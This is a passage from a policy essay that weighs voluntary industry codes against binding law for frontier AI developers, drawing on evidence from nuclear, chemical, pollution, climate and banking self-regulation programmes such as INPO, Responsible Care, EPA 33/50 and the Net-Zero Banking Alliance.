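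Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, studied the chemical industry's code, mainly in Australia. He thought the industry was among the few where self-regulation might work, because large multinationals had reputations to protect and the means to improve. He still concluded that government and outside groups needed to help oversee it. Frontier AI also has a few large companies with well-known names, but unlike in chemicals, a smaller developer may gain a great deal by ignoring a voluntary code and catching up.

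### What made nuclear self-regulation work

The favourable case comes from American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO inspects and grades each plant, and chief executives compare the grades at private meetings. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because one more serious accident could have turned the country against every operator.

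INPO had the backing of a federal regulator and an insurer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close any plant. The operators' mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered INPO's grades when it set premiums, so a bad grade made insurance more expensive.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure had some effect, but only after the regulator stepped in. INPO criticised the plant for years with little result. In March 1987, the commission ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and senior executives left.

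Nobody can say precisely how much of the industry's later improvement came from INPO, because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and every operator joined INPO, which left no outsiders to compare. The case is good evidence that self-regulation can add something to binding rules, but not that it can replace them, since each plant already needed a federal licence. Frontier developers generally need no licence to train a model, and no common insurer inspects them.

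### The case for duties whatever the threat

Supporters of binding duties want the law in place even if companies are cooperating. California's legislature took this approach in 2025 with Senate Bill 53. In Australia, Charlton still preferred in July 2026 to work through existing regulators, but by November the government was proposing binding duties.

Some support has come from developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal transparency standard in *Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook*, a June 2025 article in The New York Times. He noted that leading developers already voluntarily disclosed some of the information such a standard would cover, but warned that their incentives might change as models became more powerful. When Anthropic endorsed the Californian bill that September, it said that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back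 their safety and disclosure programmes.

A company may have mixed reasons for asking for a law. Lyon recounts that DuPont, the largest producer of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offered in 1988 to stop making them by 1999. Its offer encouraged governments to tighten the international rules, and DuPont gained most because it was ahead in developing substitutes. The ban probably still benefited the public. A developer that already publishes a safety framework would also gain from a law that makes its rivals do the same, so its support is weak evidence that the law is well designed, but better evidence that it does not trust its rivals to stay careful voluntarily.

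Supporters of binding duties worry most about irreversible harm. The pyramid starts with persuasion and gets tougher after a company misbehaves, so it works badly if the first serious failure is a disaster. Suppose a $500 million security measure would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The measure would be worth $1 billion to society but only $200 million to a developer with $200 billion to lose, so the developer would decline it. The prospect of a strict law after the catastrophe would not change that decision, because the company would already be bankrupt.

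A believable legal threat before a catastrophe might still persuade a company to adopt a safety measure, but legislators would have to know that the measure was missing, and outsiders seldom do. In Segerson's food model, when buyers cannot judge a product's safety even after using it, they do not pay more for a safer version. The market then gives the maker no reason to invest in safety, and anything less than full liability leaves the product too dangerous. Segerson still thought subsidies or a threat of regulation could solve this without a mandate, but a government that cannot see what a company is doing will not know when to carry out its threat. Frontier AI adds a further difficulty because the victim of an attack may never have been a customer.

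Competition between developers also weakens a legal threat. In the $100 million example, the developer's voluntary action was worth up to $50 million because it cut the chance of a mandate by 50 percentage points. If ten developers contribute equally to that reduction, each one's restraint lowers the chance by only about five points and is worth about $5 million to it. Delaying a model while a rival releases one could easily cost more. A statute gives every developer within its reach the same duty at the same time, so a careful company loses less to its competitors by complying. The statute does not bind rivals abroad unless they want to sell in the country that passed it.

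Defenders of the legal-threat view can cite Braithwaite's argument that regulators should rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in frontier AI. Companies that resent their regulator look for loopholes, officials write narrower rules to close them, and inspectors end up checking what is easiest to see. California's statute avoids some of this by letting developers write their own safety frameworks, but a developer can then write a weak one. Duties also achieve little if the regulator lacks the staff or expertise to notice when a company breaks them.

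The case for making companies disclose information is stronger than the case for telling them how to build models. Lenox suggested that governments use reporting requirements, such as the American register of factories' toxic emissions, to help the public distinguish good companies from bad ones. Reporting duties would leave technical choices to developers and give legislators the information they need to judge whether a code is working. Someone who thinks voluntary codes need the threat of regulation therefore has good reason to support compulsory incident reports, even while opposing compulsory safety tests.

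### How the record could separate the two views

If the legal-threat view is right, companies should promise and do more when a law looks likely, and less when it looks unlikely. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who expect voluntary schemes to work best under a strong threat, and studies of environmental programmes have tested this. The view also implies that codes that check their members and expel offenders should outperform codes that rely on trust. If a government drops a bill and developers' conduct stays the same, something other than the threat was probably keeping them careful.

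The binding-duties view predicts problems with voluntary codes even when the legal threat is strong. Developers would be most tempted to weaken a promise when a rival gets ahead, regardless of what the legislature is doing. Outsiders would tend to learn of serious lapses late, and often by accident. Once a statute is in place, the largest changes would come from companies that never signed a code or signed without intending to comply. Finding that the law only codified what every developer was already doing would count against the view.

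The best test of whether a legal threat is enough comes when a bill is close to passing and competition is intense. If developers keep expensive promises then, that would be evidence that a threat is enough. If they break those promises, waiting to legislate looks much riskier. Such moments are rare, and a company may keep its promise for other reasons, such as fear of a lawsuit.

The two views also differ on what to do when companies behave well under threat. Those who favor the threat would keep the bill in reserve, since passing it would remove the flexibility that companies were working to protect. Supporters of binding duties would pass it while companies are still complying and so have less reason to resist. Keeping the bill in reserve costs less if the government really would act when conduct slipped, and Segerson concluded that for food safety it must be prepared to do so. But a bill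 can lose its political support in an election, whereas a duty already in law stays until someone repeals it.

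## Environmental programmes and whether joining changes what companies do

Some of the best evidence on voluntary codes comes from American pollution programmes, largely because a law made companies disclose what they emitted. Since 1987, US factories that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their releases every year to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Toxic Release Inventory. Researchers can therefore track members and non-members of a programme from years before it began. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the inventory to study the chemical industry and remarked that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Outsiders have no comparable yearly data on AI developers.

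### How researchers deal with self-selection

Even with good pollution data, matching each member to a similar outsider accounts only for measured differences. If two plants look identical on paper, but one has a manager who cares about pollution and persuaded the company to join, the researcher will credit the programme with pollution cuts that the manager brought about.

A difference-in-differences study removes some of these hidden differences by subtracting the change among outsiders from the change among members. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. In the earlier example of ten AI developers, testing was already rising among signatories but not among outsiders before the code began, so the method would wrongly attribute the continuing rise to the code.

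Another way round the problem is to use an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their work on the chemical industry, give the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining a voluntary programme then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Companies join as a whole, so Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nobody has pressured it. If such plants then pollute less than similar plants elsewhere, membership is the likely reason.

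Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose that 60 per cent of plants whose sister plants are under pressure belong to the programme, compared with 20 per cent of other plants, and that average pollution is 2 per cent lower in the first group. The extra 40 points of membership have to account for the whole of that difference, so

effect of joining = difference in pollution ÷ difference in membership = −2% ÷ 0.40 = −5%.

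The answer is wrong if pressure on Dow's New Jersey plant affects pollution at its Louisiana plant other than by leading Dow to join the programme. For example, Dow's engineers might develop a cleaner process for the New Jersey plant and then install it in Louisiana, which would reduce pollution there whether or not Dow joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used several instruments and checked whether they gave consistent answers, which can reveal a bad instrument but cannot prove that all of them are good.

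### Responsible Care before and after outside audits

The American version of Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices but no pollution limits. Its pollution-prevention code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting a minimum. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

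King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. On this measure, members were dirtier than their peers when the programme began and improved more slowly than non-members afterwards.

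When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, meaning it could easily have arisen by chance. That test had little data, because it relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The evidence that membership did harm is therefore weak, but neither test gave any sign that it did good.

Members of Responsible Care improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. The programme could still have looked like a success, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved.

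Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a more negative conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, the published version of their study. They used instrumental variables on 3,278 plants, owned by 1,759 companies, between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care produced 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of reductions.

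That figure is probably less reliable than it looks. In the early version, which covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no statistically significant average effect, with estimates ranging from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The size of the effect evidently depends on the sample and on how one measures pollution. But even a 2 per cent reduction would be a very small gain from a programme that had pollution prevention as one of its main aims.

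Critics blamed the lack of outside checks, and in 2002 the industry association announced that members would need certification from independent auditors. The audits started in 2005, and every member had to complete them by the end of 2007. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

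One possible reason is that certification did not require any particular level of emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, explains that certification required a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress towards them. A company with modest goals and good paperwork could therefore pass the audit.

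The draft's findings also depend on how reductions are measured. After certification began, average emissions fell by about 58,000 pounds more at members' plants than at others, but the percentage decline was no different. Members had started with higher emissions. A plant that goes from 200,000 pounds to 160,000 and one that goes from 50,000 to 40,000 both cut emissions by a fifth, but the first cuts 30,000 pounds more. An industry association could publish an accurate figure in pounds and still give readers the wrong impression.

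One result in the draft hints in the other direction. Members' plants did somewhat better than others in 2009 and 2010, several years after the audits began. Certification may have worked slowly, in which case an average that stops in 2010 would miss most of the benefit. But two good years during a deep recession are weak evidence.

### A numerical target and fewer inspections

Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 programme gave companies a numerical target with a date. The agency invited 10,167 companies to join, and 1,294 accepted. Total releases of the programme's 17 chemicals reached the 50 per cent reduction target in 1994, a year early. However, the agency measured progress from 1988, so cuts that companies had made before it invited them also counted.

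Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, cite the EPA's own figures showing that releases of the target chemicals fell by 59.3 per cent among participants and 42.9 per cent among non-participants between 1990 and 1996. Non-participants therefore achieved most of the participants' percentage reduction without joining. The gap of about 16 percentage points might be the programme's effect or might reflect the kind of company that joined.

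Researchers who tried to separate the programme's effect from cuts companies would have made anyway reached different estimates. Khanna and Damon (1999) credited the programme with a significant reduction, which Innes and Sam report as less than 19 per cent and Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, report as 28 per cent. Innes and Sam themselves attributed a much larger total reduction to the programme, equal to more than 45 per cent of participants' 1990 emissions. They studied 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995, estimated how likely each was to join, and used the results to correct for companies that would have cut pollution anyway.

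Between 70 and 85 per cent of that effect came in 1992, the first full year after most companies joined. They may have begun with the cheapest cuts. But the drop would also have been this quick if companies had already planned the cuts when they signed up, and a statistical correction may not account for that.

Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that most of the reductions credited to the programme came before it started. Innes and Sam's sample does not fit that account well, because future participants cut their releases by only 18.5 per cent between 1988 and 1990, while the other companies cut theirs by 35.5 per cent.

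Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, then compared 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined. Some of the plants had made their own commitments to the EPA, but these commitments were not associated with lower releases. This design removes the difference between companies that join and companies that don't, but if a company's promise led it to clean up all its plants, those with their own commitments would look no better than the rest, and the researchers would miss the effect. Bi and Khanna, who also included plants whose owners had stayed out of the programme, found that participation was associated with lower releases.

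Binding law explains some of the disagreement. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and governments had already agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol. Coglianese and Nash report that when Gamper-Rabindran left those two chemicals out, the programme's apparent benefits in the chemical industry disappeared. Before it launched the programme, the EPA had also announced plans to regulate most of the 17 under the Clean Air Act.

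Companies had another legal reason to join. According to Innes and Sam, a company that had faced enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to sign up than one that had not. The record suggests that members did get relief from normal enforcement, although the EPA had said they would not.

| Share of plants in an average year | 1989–91 | 1992–95 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
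| Participants' plants with an inspection | 32.3% | 30.2% | −2.1 points |
| Other plants with an inspection | 25.4% | 28.2% | +2.8 points |
| Participants' plants facing enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% | +2.3 points |
| Other plants facing enforcement action | 6.1% | 10.6% | +4.5 points |

After adjusting for company size, pollution and other differences, Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 membership had reduced the number of inspections at a plant by 37 per cent and the chance of enforcement action by 44 per cent. They regard this as an unofficial bargain that worked, since companies cut pollution and regulators saved effort. It worked only because companies already faced inspections and penalties they wanted to avoid, so a government that does not inspect AI developers cannot offer them fewer inspections as a reason to join.

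Innes and Sam also compared states that held companies strictly liable for environmental damage, even if they had been careful, with states that required proof of negligence. Strict liability did not make companies more likely to join 33/50. It was associated with 25 to 30 per cent lower releases, but the result was only weakly significant in one of their two models and not significant in the other. This is slight evidence that liability can reduce harm without a code, and it concerns a stricter rule than the negligence law that would apply to most AI harms.

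### Climate promises

American climate programmes in the 1990s had less law behind them, because no federal rule limited greenhouse gases. Morgenstern, Pizer and colleagues evaluated Climate Wise, an EPA programme that encouraged manufacturers to save energy and reduce emissions. According to Coglianese and Nash's summary, joining changed companies' behaviour for one or two years at most. Morgenstern and Pizer also edited *Reality Check* (2007), a collection of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, including the German promises on fuel efficiency. None of its contributors found convincing evidence of a dramatic improvement.

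Under the Climate Challenge programme, electricity companies agreed with the US Department of Energy to limit their emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho compared participants with other electricity companies and found no overall difference in how much they reduced emissions. But early joiners reduced theirs more than late joiners, who seem to have relied on the reputation that the early joiners had earned. If the same thing happened with an AI code, a government could see its list of signatories grow while the typical signatory did less.

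Companies can also choose what to report. The Department of Energy ran a voluntary register of greenhouse gas reductions, and Kim and Lyon found that participants selectively reported reductions while their emissions rose. A company that has to disclose all its toxic releases is less able to report selectively, which is another reason to trust the studies that used the compulsory register.

### The better record of ISO 14001

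The strongest evidence for voluntary programmes comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A plant that adopts it must identify its effects on the environment, set goals for reducing them, check its progress and correct failures. It can then hire an outside auditor to certify that its system meets the standard.

Several early studies reported that certified companies produced less waste, but they relied on questionnaires, often answered by the same managers who had chosen the standard. Vidovic and colleagues give more weight to two later studies, by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), which compared certified and uncertified plants over time. Both found that certified plants reduced their emissions more. Russo (2009) found that a plant's emissions were lower the longer it had held its certificate. However, King and colleagues (2005) found no link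 between certification and lower emissions.

The gains were also small. According to Coglianese and Nash, certified plants in Potoski and Prakash's research were out of compliance with the law for an average of one week less than other plants. Potoski and Prakash described the fall in toxic releases as "not a very large improvement".

ISO 14001 seems to have helped, while certification under Responsible Care did not, even though the chemical association had modelled its audits on the ISO standard. This may be because companies usually seek an ISO certificate expecting to benefit from it, whereas the association imposed audits on all its members, including the reluctant ones. If so, the good results from ISO 14001 would not carry over to an AI code that required audits of every signatory. Those results might also partly reflect self-selection that the researchers failed to remove.

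Evidence that certification works is also limited in other fields. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* lists 37 studies of labels for goods and services produced in an environmentally friendly way. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found some benefit.

### What pollution law contributed

Nearly all these programmes ran alongside binding pollution law. Companies in 33/50 and competitors that had not joined both had to obey the Clean Air Act. When researchers compare members with non-members, they measure what a programme adds to the law, which may be quite different from what it would achieve alone.

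Pollution law may already have forced companies to make the cheap improvements, leaving little for a voluntary programme to add. If so, a code in a field with few rules, such as frontier AI, might achieve more than these studies suggest. But companies may have cooperated mainly because a regulator could punish them, in which case a code without a regulator behind it would achieve less.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, provide some evidence for the second possibility. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including plants whose owners had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep that promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it, which suggests that a code may not reform the worst companies.

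Short and Toffel also found that plants kept their promises more often when they had made them without an explicit threat of punishment. This complicates the view that codes work best under a legal threat. Close, routine oversight seems to help companies keep their promises, but threatening them to get them to sign may do little to change what they do afterwards.

Evidence from countries with weak enforcement is scarcer, and most of it is discouraging. Coglianese and Nash describe how Mexican officials turned to a voluntary programme for the country's tanneries because they lacked the means to enforce mandatory rules. The same weaknesses undermined the programme. Chile had more success with negotiated agreements, but it had a fairly strong regulator, and its agreements included deadlines, monitoring and penalties for companies that fell short.

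Another of Mexico's programmes, Clean Industry, promised companies two years without inspections if they hired an auditor, found their violations and corrected them. It attracted larger and dirtier plants, many of which had been fined before. After the two years, members were as likely as non-members to be fined. That might still be an improvement, if members would otherwise have kept breaking the law more often than non-members.

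Voluntary practices can also become law, which makes their long-term effect harder to measure. When the American chemical association redesigned Responsible Care in 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Nobody has shown that the code caused these laws, though supporters of voluntary standards can cite it as a case of industry trying out practices before legislators required them. Once the law requires a practice, membership no longer distinguishes careful companies from others.

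### Programme design and the size of the effect

Because results are mixed, some researchers have pooled the studies. EPOnline's *Study* (2008), a news report, describes a meta-analysis in which Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007, covering more than 30,000 companies. They measured performance by changes in pollution or in things that affect it, such as recycling. Companies outside the programmes did 7.7 per cent better than participants overall, and 24 per cent better than participants in programmes that let companies monitor themselves.

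Darnall blamed the lack of outside oversight, which allowed some companies to take credit for joining without pursuing the programme's goals. She also thought weak goals contributed, since a company that meets an easy target may still do less than a non-member that sets itself a harder one. Both explanations are plausible, but the programmes will look worse than they were if the original researchers did not fully correct for dirtier companies' tendency to join. Pooling the nine studies would not remove that bias.

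A much larger meta-analysis, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), also links results to programme design. It combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that participants had better environmental and financial results in programmes with better governance, meaning more rigorous internal rules and institutions. *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment*, a doctoral dissertation with its own meta-analysis, also attributes the conflicting findings of the past twenty years largely to differences in programme design.

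Stricter programmes may attract better companies, so the rules may not explain all of this difference. A single feature may also not be enough. Responsible Care went from having no outside audits to making them compulsory, and researchers could not detect a change in its members' emissions. An auditor can do more when the programme also sets a demanding target and removes companies that miss it.

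Innes and Sam's estimate of the effect of 33/50 is unusually large. Coglianese and Nash reviewed programmes in several countries and concluded that even where researchers find a statistically significant improvement, it is usually modest. They see voluntary programmes as at most a small supplement to regulation.

A programme's total effect also depends on how many companies join, and rigorous programmes tend to attract few. The EPA's Performance Track offered companies public recognition and some regulatory relief in return for several commitments that went beyond the law. It had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of plants that might have joined. In 2007 the agency's inspector general found that many members had not met their commitments, and that some had more violations and toxic releases than their industry's average.

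## Financial codes and whether promises last when they become costly

The pollution studies mostly follow companies through ordinary years, when keeping a promise costs about what they expected. In finance, that cost can jump within weeks after a market crash or an election. Financial codes are therefore a better test of whether promises last, although much of the evidence comes from inquiries into failures, which leave out the codes that worked.

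### Investment banks that could leave their supervisor

Until 2004, no American agency supervised the large investment banks as whole groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities. But no law required the parent companies to measure their capital or keep enough cash across the group, as SEC chairman Christopher Cox explained in May 2008.

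The SEC created a voluntary programme to fill this gap. As the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) describes, a parent company let the SEC supervise the whole group, including businesses that no regulator had covered. In return, its broker-dealer could use its own mathematical models to calculate its capital requirement, which treated it more favourably than the standard rule did. Firms also joined because a European directive threatened to restrict their business in Europe unless a regulator at home supervised the whole group. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined.

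The terms were more exact than those of most voluntary codes. Each parent had to hold capital worth at least 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. It also had to keep enough liquid resources to survive a year without unsecured loans, report regularly and accept inspections.

The programme did not limit leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its own capital. Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every dollar of capital. A 1 per cent rise in the value of those assets would increase its capital by about a third, and a 3 per cent fall would wipe out nearly all of it. Borrowing on this scale was very profitable while house prices were rising, and a firm that cut back would have given up profits that its competitors were still making.

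Bear Stearns kept its promises. By its own figures, it met the capital requirement throughout, and its liquid resources rose from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008. Then rumours spread, and lenders refused to renew even loans secured with high-quality assets. JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm that weekend, with support from the Federal Reserve.

SEC staff knew that Bear's mortgage holdings exceeded the firm's internal limits and that its risk managers were short of staff and expertise, but the Inspector General found that SEC staff had made no effort to limit those holdings. An outside expert working on the audit found no sign that they had pressed Bear to raise capital before March 2008. They acted as though they had no mandate to do so while the firm's capital ratio stayed above 10 per cent.

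Cox ended the programme in September 2008, after Lehman announced its bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch agreed to a takeover, and the other two firms chose to become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". His main reason was that firms could withdraw whenever they liked, which made them see the SEC's mandate as weaker.

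That explanation was convenient for an agency that had missed warnings, and the facts only partly support it. None of the five firms had left before the crisis. A firm that left would have lost the favourable capital rule and been exposed to the European restrictions. The SEC had also borrowed its capital standard from the international Basel rules for commercial banks, and according to the agency, no regulatory model then in use allowed for a complete loss of secured lending. Bear Stearns would have complied with a statute that imposed the same 10 per cent ratio.

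The Inspector General did not claim that poor supervision caused the collapse. The SEC division responsible for the programme called the audit "fundamentally flawed", though it accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. A companion audit covered a compulsory scheme, run by the same division, that required certain broker-dealers to file reports on risks elsewhere in their groups. Nearly a third had not filed and the division had not enforced the requirement, so legal force alone would not have made these supervisors more demanding.

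### LIBOR and the association that ran it

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a benchmark that lenders around the world used to set interest on mortgages, company loans and derivatives. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, ran it. Each working day, each bank on a panel of large banks estimated what it would pay to borrow from the others. The calculation dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. The rate depended on each bank giving an honest estimate.

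A bank could make a lot of money from a small lie in its estimate. Suppose the panel has 16 banks and the benchmark is the average of the middle eight estimates. If one of those eight banks raises its estimate by 0.02 percentage points and stays in the middle group, the benchmark rises by 0.0025 percentage points. A bank due to receive three months' interest on $100 billion would gain $625,000. During the financial crisis, banks also had a reason to submit estimates that were too low, because reporting high borrowing costs would have suggested they were in trouble.

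In June 2012, British and American authorities penalized Barclays for attempting to manipulate LIBOR and making false submissions. In response, the British government commissioned the Wheatley Review (2012), which made the case for regulating LIBOR. *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013), an American law review article, cites criticism of the lack of transparency in the British Bankers' Association's oversight committee. When the review came out, Treasury minister Greg Clark concluded that "the self-regulation of LIBOR has failed", according to the UK government's *Independent review into LIBOR published*.

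Ministers accepted all ten of Wheatley's main recommendations. These included regulating both the submissions and the running of the benchmark, making manipulation a crime, and transferring LIBOR to a new administrator (Parallel Parliament, 2012). Clifford Chance's *The Wheatley Review on LIBOR* (2012) notes that the reforms also provided for a wider panel, which banks might be compelled to join. Honest banks could also leave a voluntary panel, which would give the remaining banks more influence over the average.

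General law applied to LIBOR before these reforms, but it worked slowly. Manipulating a benchmark was not yet a specific offence, so prosecutors relied on the old offence of conspiracy to defraud. A jury convicted the trader Tom Hayes in 2015, but the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction in July 2025 because the trial judge had misdirected the jury.

The new rules did not save LIBOR either. Banks had largely stopped making the kind of loan it was supposed to measure, so even honest submitters had to rely on judgement. A stricter law could punish lying about the rate, but it could not bring back that lending. Regulators phased out LIBOR's main versions between the end of 2021 and mid-2023 in favour of rates based on actual transactions.

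### Putting the law behind Australia's banking code

Australian banks have had a voluntary code since 1993, and it had more law behind it than most because it was backed directly by contract law, which is general law. According to *Banking Code revamped post-royal commission* (Hastie, 2019), the code forms part of each customer's contract, so customers can enforce it in court or through the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which settles disputes with financial firms.

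It did not prevent widespread misconduct. In 2017 the government set up a royal commission into banking under Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge. His interim report blamed much of the misconduct on the pursuit of short-term profit, and his final report, in February 2019, proposed turning some of the banks' promises into law. Broker News' *Push for enforceable codes of conduct* quotes his reason, that there had to be adequate means to "identify, correct and prevent systemic failures in applying the code".

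Contract law is poorly suited to that task. If a bank wrongly charges 100,000 customers $40 each, it gains $4 million, but hardly any of them will sue over $40. Those who complain may get their money back while the bank keeps the rest. A regulator can act for all the customers at once.

According to the Australian Treasury (2020), Hayne proposed that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial conduct, approve codes containing "enforceable code provisions", and that breaching one of these provisions be against the law. He also wanted a way to impose mandatory codes. The other promises would remain voluntary. The Australian Banking Association's *Enforceability of Codes* (2019) emphasised this, quoting his statement that he did not intend to interfere with the broader development of industry codes.

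In December 2020, Parliament passed an Act that let ASIC designate enforceable provisions in codes it had approved, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Enforceable code provisions effective January 1 2021* (2020) explains. The Act did not itself make any promise in the banking code enforceable. Its limit to approved codes was also significant, since ASIC had approved only two of the industry's 12 codes when Wootton (2019) counted them.

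An independent review in 2021 found that banks were paying more attention to complying with their code than before. MinterEllison's *Independent review of the Banking Code released* reports that the reviewer still thought compliance could be "significantly strengthened" and urged the industry to maintain the momentum from the royal commission. The improvement followed a revised code, the new law and public hearings that had embarrassed the banks, so it is unclear from the review which of them caused it.

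Rogers, in *Banking code of practice 'needs to be law'*, describes industry codes as a fashion that began a quarter of a century earlier to fend off regulation. If so, the threat of regulation had plenty of time to fade. But showing that its fading caused the misconduct would require evidence that banks had followed the code more closely in its early years.

### The rise and closure of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

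The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is the clearest case of members abandoning a promise. It began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations backing. According to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, each bank promised to bring the emissions connected with its loans and investments into line with net zero by 2050. Within 18 months of joining, it would set targets for 2030 or sooner, starting with its most polluting sectors, and then report its progress every year. By the time membership reached 145, the alliance's banks held 41 per cent of the world's banking assets, and UNEP FI reported that over half had set such targets, which none had done before the launch.

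Members were already resisting stricter terms in 2022. Race to Zero, the UN campaign that accredited the alliance, told financial institutions that June to restrict financing for new fossil fuel projects. Some American banks threatened to leave, fearing that a joint restriction would break competition law. Banking Dive reported that the campaign then softened its wording. The alliance's chair also reassured members that Race to Zero could not impose requirements on them, according to American Banker's *Bankers told they can ignore binding fossil-finance restrictions*. Cox had said that the right to leave weakened the SEC's programme, but the Inspector General recorded no threats to leave like the ones these banks made.

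The alliance still tightened its rules in 2024 by adding emissions from capital-market activities, such as helping companies issue bonds, but by then membership was becoming expensive for American banks. Texas had begun reviewing members in October 2023, and its Attorney General warned that membership could keep banks from winning contracts with the state's public bodies. The competition-law argument against the alliance may have been weak. An opinion article in Fortune (2023) noted that, despite many accusations, nobody had yet filed a case. But in November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers over their influence on coal companies, and banks could reasonably worry about being sued next.

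The six largest US banks left the Net Zero Banking Alliance between late December 2024 and early January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration. Large Canadian banks followed within weeks. In April the remaining members voted to relax the rules. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that the guidelines, which had said that banks "shall" set targets, now only recommended it. Members could also aim for warming "well below 2 degrees" while striving for 1.5. The chair said that 90 per cent of members supported the changes.

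Banks kept leaving after the alliance loosened its rules. The Dutch bank Triodos left because it thought the new rules were too weak, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left over the summer. In October 2025 the remaining members voted to close the alliance. ESG Dive (2025) reports that the alliance's guidance stayed online, with mentions of the alliance and its signatories removed.

The order of departures suggests that banks followed one another out. Each departure left fewer members to share the criticism and legal risk, and made leaving look more normal. But American politics could also explain the order. Most of the banks that left did substantial business in the United States, and the most exposed may have left first.

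*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) found that members had not been bearing the cost of cutting emissions, so these departures do not necessarily show that cutting them had become too expensive. The paper examined loans made from 2018 to 2023 by 331 European banking groups, 34 of which had joined, and compared how each group's lending changed in the sectors that members had targeted and in other sectors. Suppose members cut lending to targeted sectors by 5 per cent while their other lending grew by 1 per cent, a gap of six points. If outsiders had the same gap, joining would have made no difference.

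This is roughly what Sastry and colleagues found. Their results rule out members having cut lending to targeted sectors by more than about 2.7 per cent relative to other banks. Members became 3 percentage points more likely to start lending to a new company in a targeted sector, and they did not increase financing for renewable power any faster than other banks.

There is little evidence that member banks instead used their influence to make borrowers cleaner. Companies whose main lender had joined were no more likely than others to set a climate target. In a sample of 844 companies with verified emissions, those borrowing mainly from members did not cut their emissions significantly more than the rest.

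Members did benefit from joining, as their environmental, social and governance ratings, which many investors use to choose shares, rose by more than half a grade on average. They also had more to gain from a better reputation, because before the alliance existed they had lent 1.39 per cent of their portfolios to mining, including oil and gas, compared with 0.47 per cent for other banks. Similarly, dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care.

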